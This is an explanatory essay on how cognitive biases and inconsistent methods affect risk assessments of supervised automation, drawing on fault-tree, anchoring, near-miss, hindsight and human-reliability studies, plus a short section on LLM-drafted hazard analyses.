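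| Underweighting rare events learned from experience | Underestimated hazard | Not in the original study | Yes |
| Near misses read as successes | Underestimated hazard | NASA staff | Yes, by the same group |
| Hindsight and outcome bias | Over-attribution to the supervisor | Anaesthetists | Yes |
| Vivid accidents that come easily to mind | Overestimated hazard | Not in the main studies | Yes |

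### Causes missing from the diagram

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. No tree is complete, so analysts have to allow for missing causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people do this with a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many were due to the causes on each branch.

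The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw a pruned tree with only three of the named branches. If they had noticed the missing branches, they would have added their share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later review, reports the results again.

| Participants | Branches removed | Number | Share given to "all other problems" | Share needed to cover the gap |
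|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students with a pruned tree moved only 16% of the missing share to "all other problems", and the second moved 28%. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, but there were only 29 mechanics, so the difference is uncertain. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still allowed too little for what was missing.

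The share needed to cover the gap was estimated from the answers of participants who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the answers depended on the diagram, but not which answers were right. A follow-up study, which may matter more for risk assessment, produced the same result and also found that participants with a pruned tree judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely. Omitting a hazard can lower the estimate of the total risk as well as the estimate for "other".

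Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested whether participants erred because they trusted the diagram to include the main causes. The study varied how credible the tree's origin seemed and found that credibility explained none of the error. The results pointed to two other explanations. People did not think of the missing causes, and some causes could reasonably go under more than one branch, so a participant who assigned such a cause to a remaining branch had not really forgotten it.

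Asking people to think of more causes, the obvious remedy, can backfire. In the 2000 study, people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who produced fewer. They found the longer task harder and apparently concluded that other problems must be rare. This happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject. More knowledgeable people relied on the causes they recalled, so the value of a brainstorming session depends on how much its participants know.

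The way a tree divides its causes also affects people's estimates. When the researchers split one branch of the car tree into two, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers the general explanation that people start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. A replication of related experiments, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect but found that it depended on context more than expected.

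A hazard analysis of an automated car may have twenty lines for sensors and software and one for "driver fails to respond". If analysts start by giving each line an equal share of the probability, this layout would make the driver look more reliable than one that listed phone use, fatigue, boredom and misunderstood warnings separately. Nobody seems to have tested this on a real assessment. But analysts do not need much detail to avoid the original error, since people judged a branch's importance about as well when it was only named as when they saw it in full.

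### Combinations of small chances

If a machine needs all 100 of its parts to work, and each part independently has a 99% chance of working, the chance that the machine fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most people would guess a much lower figure because each part seems so reliable.

Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) showed the same tendency by letting participants choose between bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid if they drew red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, replacing the marble each time. Most people chose the single draw, although it wins 50% of the time and the seven tries win 52% of the time. They made the opposite mistake when a bet required seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red. Most preferred it to the single draw, although its chance of winning is only 48%. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people make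 these mistakes because they start from the chance of drawing red on one try and don't adjust it enough.

The differences between these bets were tiny, so the choices cost the participants little. In a risk assessment the same mistake can be large, and it affects the estimates of both the hazard and the supervisor. An analyst who looks at 100 unlikely software faults one at a time will underestimate the chance that at least one occurs. The supervisor then has to get four steps right, from noticing the fault to carrying out the response. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the supervisor succeeds only 81% of the time, so an analyst who expects a figure close to 95% overestimates the supervisor.

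The chance of a failure grows with the number of occasions as well as the number of parts. Slovic and colleagues calculated that an American car trip at the time carried a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million of a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 of a disabling injury. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, those probabilities rise to about 1% and 33%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favourably than people who considered a single trip. The risk of trusting a human supervisor likewise looks much smaller for one trip than for a whole fleet.

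An analyst who multiplies the probabilities avoids this error, which is partly why formal methods exist. Intuition remains a problem when people skip the calculation, as Uber did, or when a single rating such as "simply controllable" has to cover every step the driver must take.

### Starting figures and overconfident ranges

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a figure one has just seen. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated how many Americans died each year from 40 different causes. One group first learned that motor vehicle accidents killed about 50,000, while another learned that electrocution killed about 1,000. Both figures were correct, but the second group gave lower estimates for most causes, sometimes by a factor of five.

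Anchoring also affects professionals. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents inspect a real house and value it. The valuations followed the asking price that the researchers had put in the information pack, though few agents named that price as a main consideration. A replication project led by Richard Klein (2014) found strong anchoring effects with four questions in 36 samples of participants.

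Risk assessments contain many possible anchors, such as the rating of last year's model or the usual failure probability of 0.1 for a plant operator. An anchor can make an estimate too cautious or not cautious enough, so the experiments can't be used to predict which way an assessment will err. They do give reason to suspect that assessors will give a new system's supervisor about as much credit as an old system's, even when the new job is harder.

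The wording of the question can make an even larger difference. When researchers asked how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die, the mean answer was 393. They told other participants that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die. The mean answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000, which is less than one-sixtieth of the first estimate and much closer to the true rate of about 1 per 100,000. If judgments about drivers are equally sensitive to wording, asking experts how many drivers in 1,000 would miss a warning might produce a very different failure rate from asking how many would respond for each driver who missed it.

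Analysts can express their uncertainty by giving a range instead of a single figure, but people usually make their ranges too narrow. When they set bounds that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside them 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. In a 1976 study by Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. All seven were judging the same embankment, so one unusual feature may have misled them all. But official reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study, a large assessment of American nuclear plants, were also "certain" that its error bands were too narrow.

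A narrow range may be too high or too low, but overconfidence tends to understate the average risk. Suppose an analyst's best estimate of a miss probability is 1%, but there is a one in ten chance that it is really 20%. The average is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. An analyst who ignores that chance and uses 1% understates the expected number of accidents by a factor of almost three, even though 1% is the most likely value.

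### Optimism about people

Most people think they drive better than most other people. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 93% of the American students and 69% of the Swedish students placed themselves in the more skilful half of their group. Lina Koppel and colleagues (2023) replicated the result with a larger American sample. Slovic and colleagues explain this without assuming vanity: drivers who speed and tailgate arrive safely trip after trip, and they hear about accidents only when these happen to others.

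This would lead a car owner to overestimate *themselves* as a supervisor. Someone who is sure they can catch any mistake has less reason to watch the road or stop using a phone. But it would not necessarily lead an engineer to overestimate a stranger. Someone who believes they drive better than most people might well underestimate other drivers.

The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, has a similar limit. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 55, which was longer than even their average worst-case prediction of 49 days. But this optimism disappeared when people predicted how long others would take. The fallacy could still affect safety indirectly, because a developer who expects to fix a software weakness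 in one month and needs six relies on test drivers for five months longer than planned.

Optimistic forecasts may also be insincere. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Forecasters had underestimated the cost of nearly nine in ten, and actual costs were 28% higher than forecast on average. The researchers concluded that deliberate misrepresentation was a better explanation than honest error, because forecasts had not improved in 70 years. A company that claims its drivers will catch nearly every error may have a similar motive to misrepresent.

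A less famous finding, which Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber (1989) called the curse of knowledge, fits the analyst's position better. They gave some participants companies' actual earnings, then had them predict the forecasts of participants who hadn't seen the figures. The informed participants' predictions were too close to the true earnings, although they could have made more money by ignoring what they knew. An analyst rating how drivers will handle a braking failure already knows that the brakes have failed, and may forget how long a driver needs to find out. Boeing's simulator test had a similar problem, because it left out the other alerts that could hide the MCAS failure from a crew.

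### Long safe experience

People who learn about a risk from experience often treat rare events as less likely than they are. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students a series of choices between two options. In one, they could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Half the students read these probabilities, and 36% of them took the chance. The other half learned by pressing two buttons and seeing outcomes for as long as they liked, and 72% took it.

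Much of the difference came from luck in small samples. The students typically looked at about 15 outcomes for a pair of gambles. Someone who sees seven outcomes from the risky option has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the large loss. They may draw a sensible conclusion from what they saw and still be wrong. A meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues (2018) confirmed the difference between description and experience, though the average difference was about 10 percentage points, much smaller than in this example.

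If an automated car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles on average, an owner who drives it for 7,000 miles has about an even chance of seeing none. The finding therefore applies well to owners, test drivers and managers who judge a system by its past performance. It applies less well to an analyst who works from written probabilities, because people in experiments often give rare events too much weight when the probabilities are written down, which would make the analyst too cautious.

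Even people trained in statistics can rely too heavily on small samples. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a hospital with 45 births a day or one with 15 would have more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller hospital would have about twice as many such days, but most students thought there would be little difference. In a separate study, experienced research psychologists also trusted small samples too much and greatly overestimated the chance that a result would replicate. Engineers with the same intuition would accept a few dozen successful takeovers as good evidence for a miss probability of 1%, although even 300 without a miss are barely enough.

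Past safety is especially misleading if it depended on luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied how people learn from near misses, partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Foam had regularly struck shuttles during launch without causing disaster before the strike that led to the loss of *Columbia*. In the first experiment, participants rated a manager whose space mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Students rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, as did NASA employees and contractors.

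In the second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier course for a mission. Everyone received the same failure data, but only some learned about earlier near misses. The participants who knew about the near misses chose the riskier course more often. They seemed to feel safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

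Taking comfort from a near miss can be rational. If the risk per trip is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, three safe trips reduce the expected risk from 30% to about 16%. But when reliable data have already established the risk, a few safe trips should hardly change the estimate.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people become complacent if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost occurred. The researchers limit the term to good outcomes that depended on chance and exclude last-minute efforts to avert a crisis. A test driver's successful takeover is therefore not a near miss in their sense, and managers may not treat it the same way. The Lion Air flight before the first MAX crash comes closer, because its crew was lucky to have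 a third pilot in the cockpit.

### Judging people after an accident

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, participants read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Participants who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Groups told that another outcome had occurred likewise gave that outcome a higher probability. The effect persisted even when Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

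Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a small to moderate effect. Jieying Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated Fischhoff's original experiment.

Outcome bias affects how people judge the quality of a decision, rather than the probability of an event. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described medical and financial decisions to students, including a surgeon's decision to perform a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. The students rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the surgeon had the same information in both cases. A 2023 replication with several hundred participants also found the effect.

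Professionals who review accidents also judge care more harshly when the harm is worse. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers also wrote a second version of each case, changing only the harm from temporary to permanent or the reverse. When the harm changed from temporary to permanent, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

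Both biases would help lead investigators to blame the supervisor too much. An investigator who knows that a pedestrian was crossing at a particular spot can easily see when the driver should have looked up. Many other test drivers may have looked away for just as long on an empty road, but nobody examines them. However, the biases also make the manager who removed the second operator and the engineer who suppressed the braking look worse after a death. For hindsight to shift blame from them to the supervisor, investigators must also pay more attention to the supervisor, for example because there is video of the driver but not of the manager's and engineer's decisions.

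Some hindsight is also justified, because an accident is evidence. If a driver hits a pedestrian while looking at a phone, investigators have more reason to doubt the driver's general attentiveness than they had the day before. They make a mistake only if they judge an earlier decision by information that the person who made it could not have had.

### When vivid accidents raise the perceived risk

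Some biases make people overestimate hazards. People who use the availability heuristic judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman thought this generally worked well, because common events are usually easier to remember. But dramatic events are easy to remember even if they are rare. In studies of causes of death, people thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated deaths from diabetes and stroke.

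Participants' estimates closely matched what newspapers reported. Slovic and colleagues do not conclude that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may also report what readers already worry about. Folkes (1988), in *The availability heuristic and perceived risk*, provides some experimental evidence that memorable cases affect judgements of technology. In four studies, consumers judged products more likely to fail when they could recall failures more easily.

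A crash that is in the news for weeks could lead the public to overestimate the danger of automated cars. The effect may fade, just as sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall as memories weaken. A vivid accident can also narrow people's idea of what might go wrong. Residents of flood plains tended to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to prepare for.

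Availability also explains why a complete list of hazards can alarm people. An engineer who describes every way buried nuclear waste might escape, to show how improbable each one is, may leave the audience more worried. Similarly, the students who saw the full car tree thought starting failures were more likely than those who saw the pruned tree did. Whether this effect corrects an error or creates one depends on how often the event really happens, so we cannot infer a bias towards underestimation from the psychology alone.

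### Gigerenzer's objection and the conditions for expertise

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that researchers are too quick to see errors in people's judgment. In his view, a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment where someone uses it, an idea he calls ecological rationality. An experimenter who picks questions on which a useful heuristic fails will make people look less competent than they are.

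Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) tested whether overconfidence depends on how questions are chosen. On typical general knowledge questions, their participants were right about 53% of the time but 67% confident on average. The researchers then asked which of two German cities, chosen at random from all the large ones, was larger. Participants were right 72% of the time and 71% confident, so the overconfidence had disappeared.

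The result weakens the case for overconfidence as a universal trait, but it doesn't explain why people give ranges that are too narrow. Joshua Klayman and colleagues (1999) also chose their questions at random and found only slight overconfidence when people picked between two answers. But when people gave ranges they were 90% sure of, the true value fell inside less than half of the time. An analyst expressing uncertainty about a miss probability is doing something much more like giving a range. Risk assessment also deals largely with rare and unfamiliar events, where rules learned in everyday life are least likely to fit.

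Gary Klein admired the intuition of the experienced firefighters he studied, while Kahneman was more skeptical of expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they nevertheless agreed that experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. They concluded that an expert's intuition can be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who predict share prices or distant political events don't.

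By this standard, an experienced test driver can probably judge whether they could hold a car in its lane after a steering fault, because they can try it. They get no such feedback on how a tired commuter would do. An analyst who puts a driver's miss probability at 1% will rarely learn whether it was 1% or 10%, because failures are rare and nobody records most successful rescues. Assessments therefore depend most on intuition in cases where the conditions for good intuition are largely missing.

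### From the laboratory to an assessment team

The participants in most of these experiments worked alone for a few minutes on questions that had no consequences for them. A risk assessment may take a team several months. The team has checklists, test data and reviewers, and one member may think of a cause that another forgot. Averaging independent estimates also cancels some individual errors, but it doesn't cancel an error that everyone shares, and a confident senior engineer who speaks first can give the whole team the same anchor. The fault-tree study is closer to practice than most because it used a real engineering tool and experienced mechanics, but the mechanics also worked without colleagues or repair records. Studies of working risk analysts are a better test of what such teams produce.

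*Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*, by Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues, applies the research to functional safety standards, using ISO 26262 as an example. The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable by society's moral concepts. The paper points out that the standard contains a great deal on preventing malfunctions but very little on preventing bad judgements of risk. The standard requires a good safety culture, including independence and diversity of opinion, but no specific protection against overconfidence, availability bias or hindsight bias.

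The researchers want analysts to collect judgements independently before combining them, look for the weakest parts of their own arguments, and consult general statistics when faced with a striking individual case. Companies would also have to justify any remaining risk and plan how to reduce it further. These suggestions are sensible, but the researchers draw their list of biases mostly from Kahneman's popular book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. They did not examine any actual ratings or test whether their measures would improve them. Requiring people to give additional arguments for their judgements also needs care, because in the fault-tree research, people who listed more causes made less allowance for the remaining ones.

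The paper identifies where bias could enter the standard but does not show that it did. Attributing a past decision to bias, as Appicharla does for Uber's designers, has the same weakness. An experiment can show that a bias caused an error because it compares groups that differ in only one respect, such as whether they saw the full tree. A past decision has no comparison group, and an engineer may have omitted a hazard because it did not come to mind, because the budget was too small, because a manager removed it or because a standard did not require it.

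Researchers have described so many biases that an investigator can find one to explain almost any mistake. If a company overestimates a risk, the investigator can blame availability bias, and if it underestimates the same risk, optimism bias. To support either diagnosis, the investigator would need records from before the accident that show how the team reached its estimate, and ideally a similar team that worked under different conditions and reached a different estimate. Investigators who make the diagnosis after the accident also know the outcome, so hindsight bias can affect their judgment.

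## Tests of risk assessments against each other and against outcomes

Researchers can test professional risk assessments by having several teams assess the same system and seeing how far the results differ, or by comparing a prediction with what later happens. If teams disagree, some must be wrong, but they may err in both directions and be about right on average. So only a comparison with outcomes can confirm the claim that assessments of supervised automation err towards optimism.

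### Twelve engineers and a driverless pod

In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) had 12 engineers from Europe and North America rate the same hazards to test how consistently experts apply ISO 26262. Eight had taken part in international committee discussions of the standard. The system was a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button, and no steering wheel or pedals.

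Three groups of four had 25 minutes to rate two events: the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod braking when it shouldn't. They did this four times, and the researchers reshuffled the groups before the second and fourth rounds. In the last two rounds, the groups also had rules for converting quantities such as speed and distance into severity and controllability ratings.

| Round | Rules | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it shouldn't |
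|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

QM (quality management) is the grade below ASIL A and carries no ISO 26262 requirements. In the second round, one group gave this grade to a failure that the other two rated at the second-strictest level.

The researchers had not written rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest class, but exposure ratings for the collision varied more than severity or controllability ratings. Controllability ratings varied more with the rules than without them, apparently because the groups read the rules with different assumptions. The participants also attributed their disagreements to differences in experience, training and national culture.

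Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the ratings were right, because the researchers told the participants not to question the rules, and some rules look odd. For example, when a collision is less than a second away, a pod travelling at 11 to 16 km/h counts as easier to control than a slower one.

Khastgir and colleagues do mention a bias toward lower levels. Stricter levels cost more, so carmakers are always under pressure to avoid them. This is plausible, but the workshop did not test it, since nobody there had to pay for a high rating. The experiment shows that experts use the scales inconsistently, but it could not test whether they expect too much of drivers, because the pod had no supervisor.

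### Seven teams assess the same ammonia plant

The European ASSURANCE project ran a much larger comparison between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams, including consultants, research institutes and Britain's safety regulator, analysed a plant that stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. All the teams had the same documents and could visit the site and question its staff. Six of them estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen.

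The table shows how many times higher the highest estimate was than the lowest for six of these accidents.

| Accident | At first | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Arm for unloading ships breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Arm for unloading trucks breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
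| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Some of the initial spread came from how the exercise was set up. The teams had little access to the plant's staff and assumed different pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. The coordinators set common values for these and had the teams recalculate. That brought the pipe estimates much closer together, but for four of the 11 accidents the highest estimate was still more than 100 times the lowest. The teams had also used different failure databases, or taken different numbers from the same one.

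One team caused most of the disagreement about the truck's unloading arm. It divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Failure data had been published only for the first, so the analysts guessed the figures for the other three, and these guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. But the other teams may have been too optimistic, because the fault-tree experiments showed that people tend to allow too little for causes that an analysis doesn't list separately.

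The disagreement was partly systematic. The same team gave the highest estimate for nine of the 11 accidents at first, and for seven after the recalculation. Teams evidently have habits that push their results in one direction. The exercise had no accident record to compare the estimates with, so nobody can tell whether the cautious team or the others were closer to the truth.

The teams agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely, and they largely agreed on the most likely ones. An assessment can therefore be useful for deciding which hazard to fix first even when it is unreliable for judging whether the total risk is tolerable.

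Analysts also seem unaware of how much they disagree. In an earlier European exercise on systems reliability, which Lauridsen and colleagues cite, each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. These professionals showed the same overconfidence that psychologists found in the laboratory.

Even when risk assessments differ only at random, approved systems can be more dangerous than assessed. Suppose 100 plants all carry twice the tolerable risk. Half the assessments overstate the risk threefold and the other half understate it threefold. The 50 plants with the low estimates pass, and each is three times as dangerous as estimated. A regulator who looked only at plants in operation would find that every risk had been underestimated, although the analysts as a group did not favor low figures.

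### How human reliability analysis produces a number

ASSURANCE left out any detailed analysis of human factors, so it did not test how much credit analysts give to operators. Nuclear engineers have tested this more directly. They use human reliability analysis, a family of methods that assign probabilities to human errors. One of the oldest is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its main steps are:

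1. Divide the task into diagnosis, which means working out what is wrong, and the actions that follow.
2. Read the probability of a failed diagnosis from a curve based on the time available. The standard curve for a control-room crew gives 1 after one minute, 0.1 after ten, 0.01 after 20 and 0.001 after 30.
3. Look up a basic error probability for each action, such as 0.003 for skipping an item in a long written procedure.
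4. Adjust these probabilities for conditions such as stress.
5. Allow for errors that make other errors more likely, and for the chance that somebody notices an error and corrects it.
6. Combine the probabilities of all the ways in which the task can fail.

SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC published in 2005, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for every diagnosis and 0.001 for every action. The analyst multiplies these figures by factors for available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, displays, fitness for duty and work processes.

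For example, a crew may be under high stress (×2) in a moderately complex situation (×2) with poor displays (×10). The combined multiplier is 40, so the probability of a failed diagnosis would be 0.4. When at least three factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H applies a correction that keeps the result from exceeding 1:

0.01 × 40 / (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.29.

If stress also doubles the probability of a failed action to 0.002, the crew's total probability of failure is still about 0.29, compared with 0.011 under normal conditions throughout. The difference comes from the three labels the analyst chose.

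The allowance for related errors can matter just as much. Suppose two people each miss a fault 1% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000 times. THERP also has a setting for high dependence, in which the second person's miss probability *P* becomes (1 + *P*)/2 once the first has missed. Both then miss the fault about once in 200 times. Anyone who credits a second person in a test car also has to choose how dependent to assume the two people's errors are.

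THERP's curve puts a trained crew's chance of diagnosing an unfamiliar problem within the first minute at zero. A pilot sorting through conflicting warnings is making this kind of diagnosis, unlike a driver correcting a drifting car. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX allowed pilots only seconds to make it.

### Predictions and crews in a simulator

The International HRA Empirical Study compared the predictions of several human reliability analysis (HRA) methods with what crews did. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* names this as the study's most notable difference from earlier benchmarks, which had compared methods with each other. According to the NRC, teams of analysts assessed a set of predefined actions, nuclear plant crews performed them in a simulator at Halden in Norway, and an independent group of experts compared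 the results.

Fourteen crews took part in the earlier study. A later American study with four crews was meant to confirm and expand on its findings (Liao, Forester and colleagues, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, 2014). *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports the figures from both studies.

In the international study's first scenario, a tube breaks in one of the plant's steam generators, where hot water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water. The crew has to find the damaged generator and isolate it. In the easy version, radiation alarms point to the leak almost at once. In the hard version, a steam pipe breaks at the same time and the radiation readings fail.

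In the second scenario, the generators lost their water supply. The procedure told crews to start emergency cooling of the reactor once the water level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. In the hard version, two of the gauges stuck slightly above 12% although the true level was zero, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never have started the cooling.

One test changed only what the crew could see. A relief valve stayed partly open, and each crew had five minutes to order a second valve closed to block the leak. Half the crews had an indicator that correctly showed the relief valve as open, and none of them failed. For the other half, the indicator wrongly showed it as closed, and ordering the second valve closed was then one of the two hardest of the nine actions in the tube-rupture scenarios.

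Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each action, the analysts' predictions differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 in the tube-rupture scenarios and about 10 in the loss of water supply. For most actions in the American study, the predictions differed by a factor of 10 to 30. No method consistently predicted lower failure probabilities than the others. Some analyses gave nearly the same probability to actions at which no crew failed and actions at which most crews failed.

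In both studies, the analysts fairly systematically underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest actions, and many of their predictions fell below the range compatible with the results. In the hardest American scenario, a failed electrical panel produced so many alarms that they masked a loss of cooling to the reactor's pumps. All but one of the methods underestimated how often crews would fail at that action.

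For the other actions, most predictions fell within the range, but one action produced a clear error in the opposite direction. The analysts had to predict whether a crew that missed the deadline for starting the emergency cooling would start it within the next 25 minutes. The crews started it shortly after the deadline, but many analysts had assumed that one failure made the next more likely.

On this evidence, human reliability methods were too optimistic about people in the hardest situations and mainly inconsistent elsewhere. But the studies could detect optimism far more easily than pessimism. A predicted failure rate of 5% is clearly too low if most crews fail. If none of the 14 crews fails, however, the true rate could be 5% or 0.05%, so that prediction could be 100 times too high and the results would not show it.

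The ranking of the actions is also a problem, because it depended partly on how many crews failed. If several crews failed at an action by bad luck, that action would have moved up the ranking and the prediction for it would have looked too low. The pattern appeared in both studies, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it. The researchers also set stricter deadlines than ordinary nuclear assessments do, and some crews that missed them still managed the emergency successfully.

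These hard scenarios would be rare in a nuclear plant, but they resemble the failures that supervisors of automation face. A false reading, a display that hides the cause and too many alarms at once also made the 737 MAX failure hard to diagnose. The simulator crews had colleagues, written procedures and usually many minutes to act. Motorists have none of these advantages. Nobody has shown that the same methods overestimate motorists by as much, but they are unlikely to be more accurate for motorists than for the crews.

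### Hazards that the analysis leaves out

All seven ASSURANCE teams identified the most important accidents at the ammonia plant, which suggests that analysts tend to find the important accidents when the technology is familiar. Analysts of new automation have fewer past accidents to learn from and must also consider how people and software affect each other.

In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four risk assessment methods on driverless haul trucks, an automated underground coal-cutting system and a remotely controlled coal processing plant. They held a one-day workshop on each system with eight or nine people from the industry, who later rated the methods from 1 to 5.

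| Method | How it looks for hazards | Effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZID | Discussion of what could go wrong | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | Ways each part or function could fail | 3.70 | 3.63 |
| STPA | Commands that could be missing, wrong or badly timed | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| SAfER | Ways people might respond, such as guessing, copying others or doing nothing | 3.96 | 3.50 |

The methods produced similar information, and Hassall and colleagues concluded that none was enough alone. Participants found it hard to keep FMECA focused on people rather than equipment. HAZID was the most familiar method, but it relied on their knowledge of past events, which makes it harder to use for a new system. SAfER prompted them to consider that a person might forget or put off a task. An analyst who assumes the supervisor is attentive can easily overlook that possibility.

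The ratings differ too little to show which method is best, and they measure participants' opinions of the methods rather than how many hazards the methods missed. Counting missed hazards would have required a list of the real ones. All three workshops used the methods in the same order, starting with HAZID, so ideas from one method could have helped with the next. Nobody completed a full SAfER analysis in the time available.

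In *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, Hoem (2022) found that few approaches to assessing the risk of autonomous ships had been published when she began her research in 2017, and even fewer considered hazards that arise between people and automation. She argues that accurate numerical estimates are not feasible with so little data and such complex software. Instead, she proposes that operators and designers work through scenarios together, and she tried this on a prototype control centre for an autonomous city ferry. Her review shows that analysts lacked suitable methods, which makes omissions likely, but she did not count omissions in actual assessments.

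Engineers have recently begun to use large language models to draft hazard analyses. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several tests of such drafts. Simon Diemert and Jens Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses. Another study had four models generate scenarios for HAZOP, a method that examines deviations from normal operation, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed for an STPA analysis. ChatGPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may well do better.

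Siddique is more concerned about how the draft affects the engineer who reviews it. The draft may narrow the engineer's idea of what counts as a hazard. Checking it leaves less time to look for missing hazards, and the engineer may doubt a hazard that the model did not list. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole analysis. Siddique argues that these effects multiply.

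An example with invented numbers shows how this could leave the company worse off. An engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards, a model finds 50%, and the two miss hazards independently. If reading the draft first triggers all four effects, and each removes a fifth of what the engineer would otherwise have found, the engineer finds only about 29% (0.8⁴ × 70%). Together they then find 64%, less than the 70% the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer instead finishes a separate analysis before seeing the draft, with as much time as before, together they find 85%.

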